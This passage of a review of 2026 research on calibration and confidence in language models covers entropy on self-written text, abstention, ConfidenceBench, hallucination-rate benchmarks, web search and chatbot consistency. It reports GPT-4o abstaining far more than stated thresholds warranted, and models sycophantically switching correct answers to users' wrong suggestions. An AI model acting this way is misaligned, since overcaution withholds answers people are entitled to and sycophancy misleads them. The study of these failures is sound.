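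*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports that post-trained models' entropy is three to four times lower on text they wrote themselves than on other text. For the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B, median entropy was 0.02 nats per token on its own replies and 1.74 nats per token on ordinary web pages.

Web pages differ from chat replies in many ways, so Asvin G. and Lindsey also had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts. They then ran each model on all the answers and recorded the entropy of its next-token predictions. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers, so the result can't be due to one model writing more predictable text than the others.

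They also changed where the text appeared. Llama's entropy was lower when an answer was in the assistant's turn than when it was in the user's turn or had no chat template. In all three positions, its entropy was lowest on its own answers. The base version showed neither effect clearly. These effects resemble the ownership bias, in which models state more confidence in answers shown as their own, but nobody has tested whether they share a cause.

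The gap between a model's own text and other models' text also grew with model size, from close to zero at about 2 billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. According to the abstract, the three- to fourfold difference holds across size classes. If that difference refers to the same-prompt comparison, the claim doesn't fit this result.

#### The effect of each training stage

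OLMo 3 32B, an open model with published checkpoints, allowed the researchers to follow the effect through post-training:

| Stage | Entropy on the model's own text, compared with other models' text |
|---|---|
| Base | No clear difference |
| SFT | Lower in the assistant's turn, higher elsewhere |
| DPO | Lower in all three positions |
| RLVR | Lower in all three, with a wider gap |

SFT and DPO normally train a model on existing text rather than on responses it writes during training. A model can therefore come to process its own text differently from other text without being trained on such responses. The evidence comes from one series of checkpoints, so it doesn't show that other training recipes would produce the effect in the same order.

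#### Choosing a topic before replying

Post-trained models also vary less in what they write about. Asvin G. and Lindsey used eight open-ended prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled 50 replies to each. For every prompt, the chat model's replies concentrated on fewer topics than the base model's.

That could happen even if the model chose its topic while writing. To test for an earlier choice, the researchers started the reply themselves with words such as "Haggis is". In the chat model, this led to higher entropy later in the reply after the open-ended prompt than after a prompt that had asked for haggis. In the base model it led to lower entropy. (One sentence in the paper gives the opposite direction for the chat model, but the figure and the argument agree on this one.)

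Stronger evidence comes from a further experiment, in which the researchers told Llama to answer and then report whether someone else had written the start of its reply. After it had answered an open-ended prompt freely, they replaced its stored activations for the user's message with those from a prompt about a specific topic. In all eight subject areas, this could make the model wrongly report that someone else had written its opening. The stored activations for the prompt must therefore contain some information about the intended topic before the model writes the first word of its reply.

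#### Surprise as a cause of entropy

The surprise of a token, $S$, is the model's log loss on it. The entropy of the model's prediction, $H$, is the average surprise expected under that prediction. Surprise is rarely high on text the model generated itself, which may help keep the model's entropy low.

Asvin G. and Lindsey added a single token to a fixed text, chose it from different ranks of the model's predictions, and measured the entropy $H'$ of the next prediction. The results roughly followed a straight line:

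$$\frac{H'-H}{H}\approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H}+\beta$$

A token that was more surprising than expected raised the entropy, and one that was less surprising than expected lowered it. The sensitivity $a$ was similar in the base and chat models. The constant $\beta$ was close to zero for both models on web text, but strongly negative for the chat model at the start of an assistant's turn, where entropy fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

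Researchers could decode both surprise and entropy from the hidden states. To test which affected the output, they used steering, which pushes the activations towards those typical of high or low values. Steering towards higher surprise raised the entropy of the output by roughly the intended amount. But steering along the entropy signal over a range of 0.93 nats changed the output's entropy by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 nats on web text.

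Entropy is therefore easy to decode here, but this representation of it has almost no effect on the output. The two steering tests used different layers and strengths, so they aren't perfectly comparable, but the difference in their effects is large. How the surprise signal changes entropy remains unknown, and the signal may account for only part of the low entropy on a model's own text.

The model's report about who wrote its opening relied on activations other than the surprise and entropy signals. When the researchers transferred only the part of the replaced activations that lay along those signals, the report didn't change. Transferring the rest had the same effect as transferring everything. A model's reports about its own text can therefore depend on different activations from the ones that control its entropy, which might also help explain why stated confidence and output probabilities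 often disagree.

None of these experiments measures calibration, because the prompts had no answer key.

### Confidence and the decision to abstain

A model could have a useful confidence signal without using it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use confidence to decide when not to answer. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options and measured GPT-4o's confidence from its token probabilities, corrected with a fitted temperature. They then asked the same questions again, adding abstention as a fifth option.

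GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions and answered 69% of the rest correctly, compared with 64% when it had to answer every question. Its earlier confidence was a better predictor of whether it would abstain than the question's difficulty or wording. When its confidence was 10 percentage points higher, it was about 12 points less likely to abstain. This is a correlation, so confidence could be a by-product of whatever made the model abstain.

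To test for a causal effect, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B. They chose 25 questions on which it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was slight. They used the difference between the two groups' average activations as a confidence direction. Subtracting this direction raised the abstention rate from 28% to 66.5%, and adding it lowered the rate to 7%. Accuracy on the answered questions was 59% when the direction was subtracted and 54% when it was added.

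The direction clearly causes a change in behaviour. Whether it represents confidence or a readiness to abstain is less clear, because the researchers defined it partly by the probability of the abstention option. They did so because they wanted activations from the setting in which the model decides whether to abstain. However, the two groups differed more in the probability of the best answer (0.64 against 0.29) than in the probability of abstaining (0.12 against 0.27). A cleaner test would be to take the direction from questions with no option to abstain and check whether it has the same effect.

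The follow-up analysis has the same weakness. It attributes 67% of the steering effect to probability moving from the abstention option to the answers. But the model abstains when that option has the highest probability, so this shift was almost guaranteed to account for a large share of the effect.

#### Following a stated threshold

The researchers also told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence exceeded a given threshold, as in the tests of behavioural calibration that Kalai and colleagues proposed. The model abstained more often when the threshold was higher or its earlier confidence was lower. But it was far too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it should have abstained only at thresholds above 80%, but it was already abstaining half the time at a threshold of about 46%.

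A model that uses its confidence can therefore still use it badly. A developer could correct for this bias by lowering the threshold in the prompt, but the right adjustment would differ between models. The four models in the study gave very different weight to their own confidence relative to the stated threshold, and the threshold had little effect on Gemma until the researchers reworded the instructions.

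#### What the signal contains

Stated confidence also predicted abstention in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities. It was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the two measures had a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4.

In Gemma, probes at the last token before the answer explained 58% of the variation in corrected token probabilities and 39% of the variation in stated confidence. At the same position, a probe for whether the answer was right had an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 of the token probabilities themselves. Gemma's hidden states thus contained a good deal of information about how confident it would appear but little about whether it was right, a problem that better decoding wouldn't solve.

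### Uncertainty and giving way to users

Confidence may also affect what a model does after it answers. Models often change a correct answer when a user objects, and researchers usually attribute this to sycophancy learned in preference training. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked how much of this behavior depends on uncertainty instead.

Seven post-trained models answered medical, economics and business questions with ten options. Each open model answered every question 100 times at temperature 1, and GPT-5.4 answered a smaller set 50 times. The entropy of these answers measured the model's uncertainty. In a separate conversation, the model chose from four of the options, and the user then suggested another, which was always wrong. The table shows how often the models switched to the suggested answer, averaged over all seven.

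| Questions | Same answer in every sample | Some variation |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% |

Part of the increase for economics comes from Llama 3.3 70B, whose rate rose from 7% to 77%, though its answers varied on only about 4% of those questions (roughly 35). The average for the other six models still rises to 31%. OLMo 3.1 32B did not show the effect on the treatment and business questions, where it switched about equally often in both cases.

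Guo, Yan and colleagues call switching at zero entropy "pure sycophancy", which claims too much. A hundred identical answers don't establish complete certainty, since an option with a 1% chance would be missing from 37% of samples that size. They also tested no base models, so they can't show that preference training caused the switching. And they measured uncertainty without changing it, so questions that produce varied answers may differ in other ways that make a model more likely to accept a wrong suggestion.

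One such difference is how plausible the suggestion looks. Models switched more when the suggestion was the wrong option they had picked most often in their own samples, even on questions where they had seemed certain. Attributing the suggestion to an expert, such as the attending physician, also generally increased switching.

The results fit better with a role for uncertainty than the weak correlations that Qi and Lerman found for health claims. They measured uncertainty from a single rating instead of many sampled answers.

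It could be sensible for an uncertain model to give way if the user is often right. Holding firm can also be a mistake, since a model may give the same wrong answer in all 100 samples. Every suggestion in this experiment was wrong, so the results can't show whether uncertainty makes models more willing to accept good corrections in particular or any suggestion at all.

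## Tests of deployed models

Companies rarely release the weights or base versions of their leading commercial models, and often reveal few or no token probabilities. Outsiders can still ask a model how confident it is, ask it the same question many times, or record when it declines to answer. Stated confidence and agreement among repeated answers both give a number to compare with accuracy, but declining doesn't, because it depends on the model's instructions and incentives as well as its confidence.

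These tests also measure a product rather than the model alone. The company may have added hidden instructions or web search, and it often lets users choose how long the model reasons.

### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested the stated confidence of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The first author wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that they wouldn't end up in training data. There were 50 of each kind:

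- Spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up if someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over onto a table.
- High-precision maths, where one slip in rounding leads to a plausible wrong option.
- Word lookup, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel.
- Unknowable facts, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

Each question had four options. Each model had to answer with a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100 for its confidence. The prompt defined 100 as complete certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess. Every model answered the full set of questions three times at temperature 1.

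The main measure was the Brier score. A model that guesses at random and states 25% confidence scores 0.1875 on average, which the paper uses as a baseline. The researchers treated a refusal or an unreadable reply as a random answer with 25% confidence, because leaving these replies out would have improved the scores of models that refuse the hardest questions. But most refusals came on word-lookup questions, and most of those refusals were about copyright. A model that won't quote a book therefore gets the same score as one that guesses and states 25% confidence. GPT-5 Nano refused most often, at 18.7%, while the Claude and Gemini 3.1 models almost never did.

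The last column of the table shows $a(1-a)$, the Brier score that each model would get if it always gave its overall accuracy $a$ as its confidence.

| Model | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.208 |
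| GPT-5, standard effort | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 0.121 | 75.8% | 0.076 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.131 | 72.1% | 0.091 | 0.201 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.133 | 70.5% | 0.083 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 0.141 | 74.9% | 0.078 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.149 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.183 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.207 |
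| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.227 | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first only on unrounded scores, and its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and the human tester is smaller than the variation between runs. The two models have the same rounded score, but Gemini answered more questions correctly, which lowers the Brier score whatever confidence a model states. Opus 4.6's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Its score was 0.079 better than if it had stated the same confidence for every answer, compared with 0.040 for Gemini. The human tester had the largest improvement, at 0.103, but was a single volunteer with internet access and one minute per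 question.

Five models scored worse than the random baseline. This overstates the problem for Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose stated confidence still scored better than a constant confidence level would have. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the same as a constant, Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly worse, and only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored far worse.

#### Spread and clustered confidence

Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range of confidence values, and its accuracy rose with the confidence it stated. It was somewhat underconfident on all four kinds of question. Flash-Lite nearly always stated a confidence either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and its accuracy hardly rose with its confidence. It was severely overconfident on spatial and word-lookup questions.

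A model that stated only 25% and 90% could still be calibrated and separate safe answers from guesses, so the two clusters are not a fault in themselves. Flash-Lite's problem was that too many answers in its upper cluster were wrong. The lower cluster may come partly from the prompt, which gave 25 as the number for a random guess. Stated confidence can change with the wording of the request, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues used only one wording.

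The unknowable questions were also easier for models than their name suggests. Models often stated 25% confidence but were right far more often than that, so something in the options or in the models' general knowledge must have helped. The human tester got 28% right. Because the questions are private, outsiders can't check which ones had guessable answers.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that larger models in the same generation are better calibrated. This holds when each company's models run at comparable settings, but GPT-5 Mini and Nano both had better Brier scores than the full GPT-5 at low effort.

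### How often models guess

A different kind of test records whether a model answers at all. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, has 3,000 questions with free-form answers on subjects including law, health and software engineering. The model may decline to answer. The firm reports accuracy over all the questions and what it calls a hallucination rate:

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{declined}}$$

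The rate covers only the questions that the model didn't answer correctly, and gives the share on which it produced a wrong answer instead of declining or getting part of it right. In fall 2026 it varied enormously among leading models:

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
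| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

A model with a high rate can still get most of its answers right. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second for accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which was 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 48 for Claude Opus 5.5. Together with the rates in the table, these scores imply that Carbon got about 59% of all the questions right and 5% wrong, while Opus got about 65% right and 17% wrong, more than three times as many errors as Carbon.

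#### Why this isn't calibration

The test doesn't record models' confidence, so it can't compare confidence with accuracy. Suppose two models have the same knowledge and, if asked, would both report 100% confidence on 60 of 100 questions and 40% confidence on each of the rest. If they would get all of the first 60 right and 16 of the other 40, both are perfectly calibrated. But if one answers every question, it gets 76 right and 24 wrong, for a hallucination rate of 100%, while the other has a rate of zero if it declines the 40 uncertain questions.

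The models differ in how confident they must be before they answer. The cautious model wins by 60 to 52 on the net score, which subtracts a point for each wrong answer. The model that guesses more has the higher plain accuracy, as expected from the argument about right-or-wrong grading.

Results for real models show the same separation. Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview an accuracy of 55% and a net score of 33 on the original version of the test, which implies a hallucination rate of about 49%. Yet this model tied for the best Brier score on ConfidenceBench. It stated useful confidence values when asked for them, but often answered when it didn't know. The two tests use different questions, which may explain some of the contrast.

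Its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, had a rate of 88% when the test came out in November 2025, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Its accuracy was about the same as the newer model's, at 56%. The rate nearly halved while accuracy barely changed, which suggests that Google mainly changed the model's willingness to answer rather than its knowledge.

A low rate doesn't always show good judgment, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In one set of results from the original test, Artificial Analysis reported the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. It declined or gave a partial answer on 99% of the questions it didn't get right.

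Rates from the original test aren't comparable with those in the table. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and revised others that were ambiguous or mistaken.

### Web search and stated confidence

Many deployed models can search the web, so their errors may come from a bad search as well as from memory. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) compared four models with and without search on 783 factual questions about events before their training data ended. The current version of the paper reports experiments from August 2026. The models could search up to twice per question or not at all, and stated a confidence from 0 to 1. The table shows each result without search, then with it.

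| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% → 84.6% | 0.10 → 0.27 | 0.11 → 0.31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% → 74.7% | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.17 → 0.33 |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% → 90.7% | 0.10 → 0.17 | 0.15 → 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% → 86.8% | 0.08 → 0.21 | 0.16 → 0.41 |

Kale concludes that search makes models more accurate but also overconfident. The published numbers don't support the claim of overconfidence. With search, GPT-5 got 9.3% of the questions wrong. If it had stated complete certainty every time, its ECE and Brier score would both have been 0.093, but they were 0.17 and 0.29. Both measures are higher than the error rate for all four models, which overconfidence alone can't produce. Either the models stated low confidence in many right answers, or the calibration and accuracy figures describe different sets of answers.

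Other figures in the paper conflict too. GPT-5 searched on 655 of the questions, and had answered 237 of those correctly without search. Even if it got all the other 128 questions right, its accuracy without search would be only 47%, well below the reported 75.5%. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 conflict in the same way.

The gain in accuracy is more believable because it appears in both sets of figures. On the questions where it searched, each model corrected between 246 and 309 wrong answers and changed between 22 and 33 right answers to wrong ones. It is still unclear whether search affects calibration, and in which direction.

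Search could mislead a model about its own accuracy, because a source that looks authoritative can support a wrong answer as firmly as a right one. In one case, a model was asked who was president of Mozambique in 1996. It ran a sensible search but relied on a newspaper article from 1975, and named Samora Machel instead of Joaquim Chissano.

Kale also wrote 288 questions whose answers had changed since the models' training, such as who currently runs a company. The models searched on 88% to 94% of these, and got every question wrong when they didn't search. Their overall accuracy was 61% to 71%. A well-calibrated model should have very low confidence when it answers such a question from memory, but the paper reports no calibration results for this set.

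### Answers that change from day to day

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The staff compared the replies with answers they had prepared and judged them on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and "civic responsibility", which includes balance on political questions.

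The October 2026 report found that many answers were accurate and that no chatbot repeated the main false claims associated with the more sensitive questions. The errors were often about time or place. Chatbots presented old figures as current, or described a rule that applies in one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere.

The Turkish news channel TRT Haber, in *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, identified the five chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and described some of their errors. When asked when England last won a major football trophy, several of them answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, though Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini once calculated how many migrants had arrived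 by small boat in the first half of the year by subtracting July's arrivals from a running total. It subtracted correctly, but the total also included 1 August.

Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said that the chatbots used the same confident tone whether an answer was right, out of date or about something that hadn't happened yet. His criticism concerns wording, and Full Fact's five criteria don't include a numerical confidence, so the results don't give a calibration error.

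The share of days on which a chatbot gave each answer is also not a direct substitute for semantic confidence, which assumes repeated samples from one model with one prompt. Over ten weeks, a company may update the model, and a search may return a different page. If the chatbot's answer changes from "2022" to "2025", the cause could be random variation, a correction or a new source. Asking each question many times on the same day would help distinguish these causes.

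Mesut Cicek of Washington State University and colleagues asked ChatGPT to judge more than 700 scientific claims true or false, repeating each claim ten times in identical words. HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026) reports that ChatGPT was right about 80% of the time and that its answers on several claims split evenly between true and false. Cicek treats the inconsistency as a failing, and it is one for someone who asks only once, because a single reply doesn't reveal the split. But an even split is a semantic confidence of 0.5, which is appropriate if the model has no information favoring either answer.

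### Why these tests can't identify the cause

A difference between two deployed models could come from any stage of training. Claude Opus 4.6 had an ECE of 0.069 on ConfidenceBench and Opus 4.5 had 0.141, with nearly the same accuracy. Anthropic might have changed the pretraining data, the instruction examples, the preference training or the rewards for checkable answers, and the scores alone don't show which. Similarly, the fall in Gemini's hallucination rate could be due to a penalty for wrong answers during reinforcement learning or to supervised examples of declining to answer.

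The difference might not come from training. ConfidenceBench tested GPT-5 at three settings that use the same base model and differ only in reasoning effort. The Brier score was 0.141 at low effort and 0.117 at standard effort. The Artificial Analysis table compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's models at maximum effort with Google's at high effort, so part of the gap may come from the difference in effort.

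Developers could separate these causes by measuring calibration after every training stage, with the same questions, prompt and effort setting. Outsiders who have only the finished product cannot make even the before-and-after comparison that OpenAI published for GPT-4.
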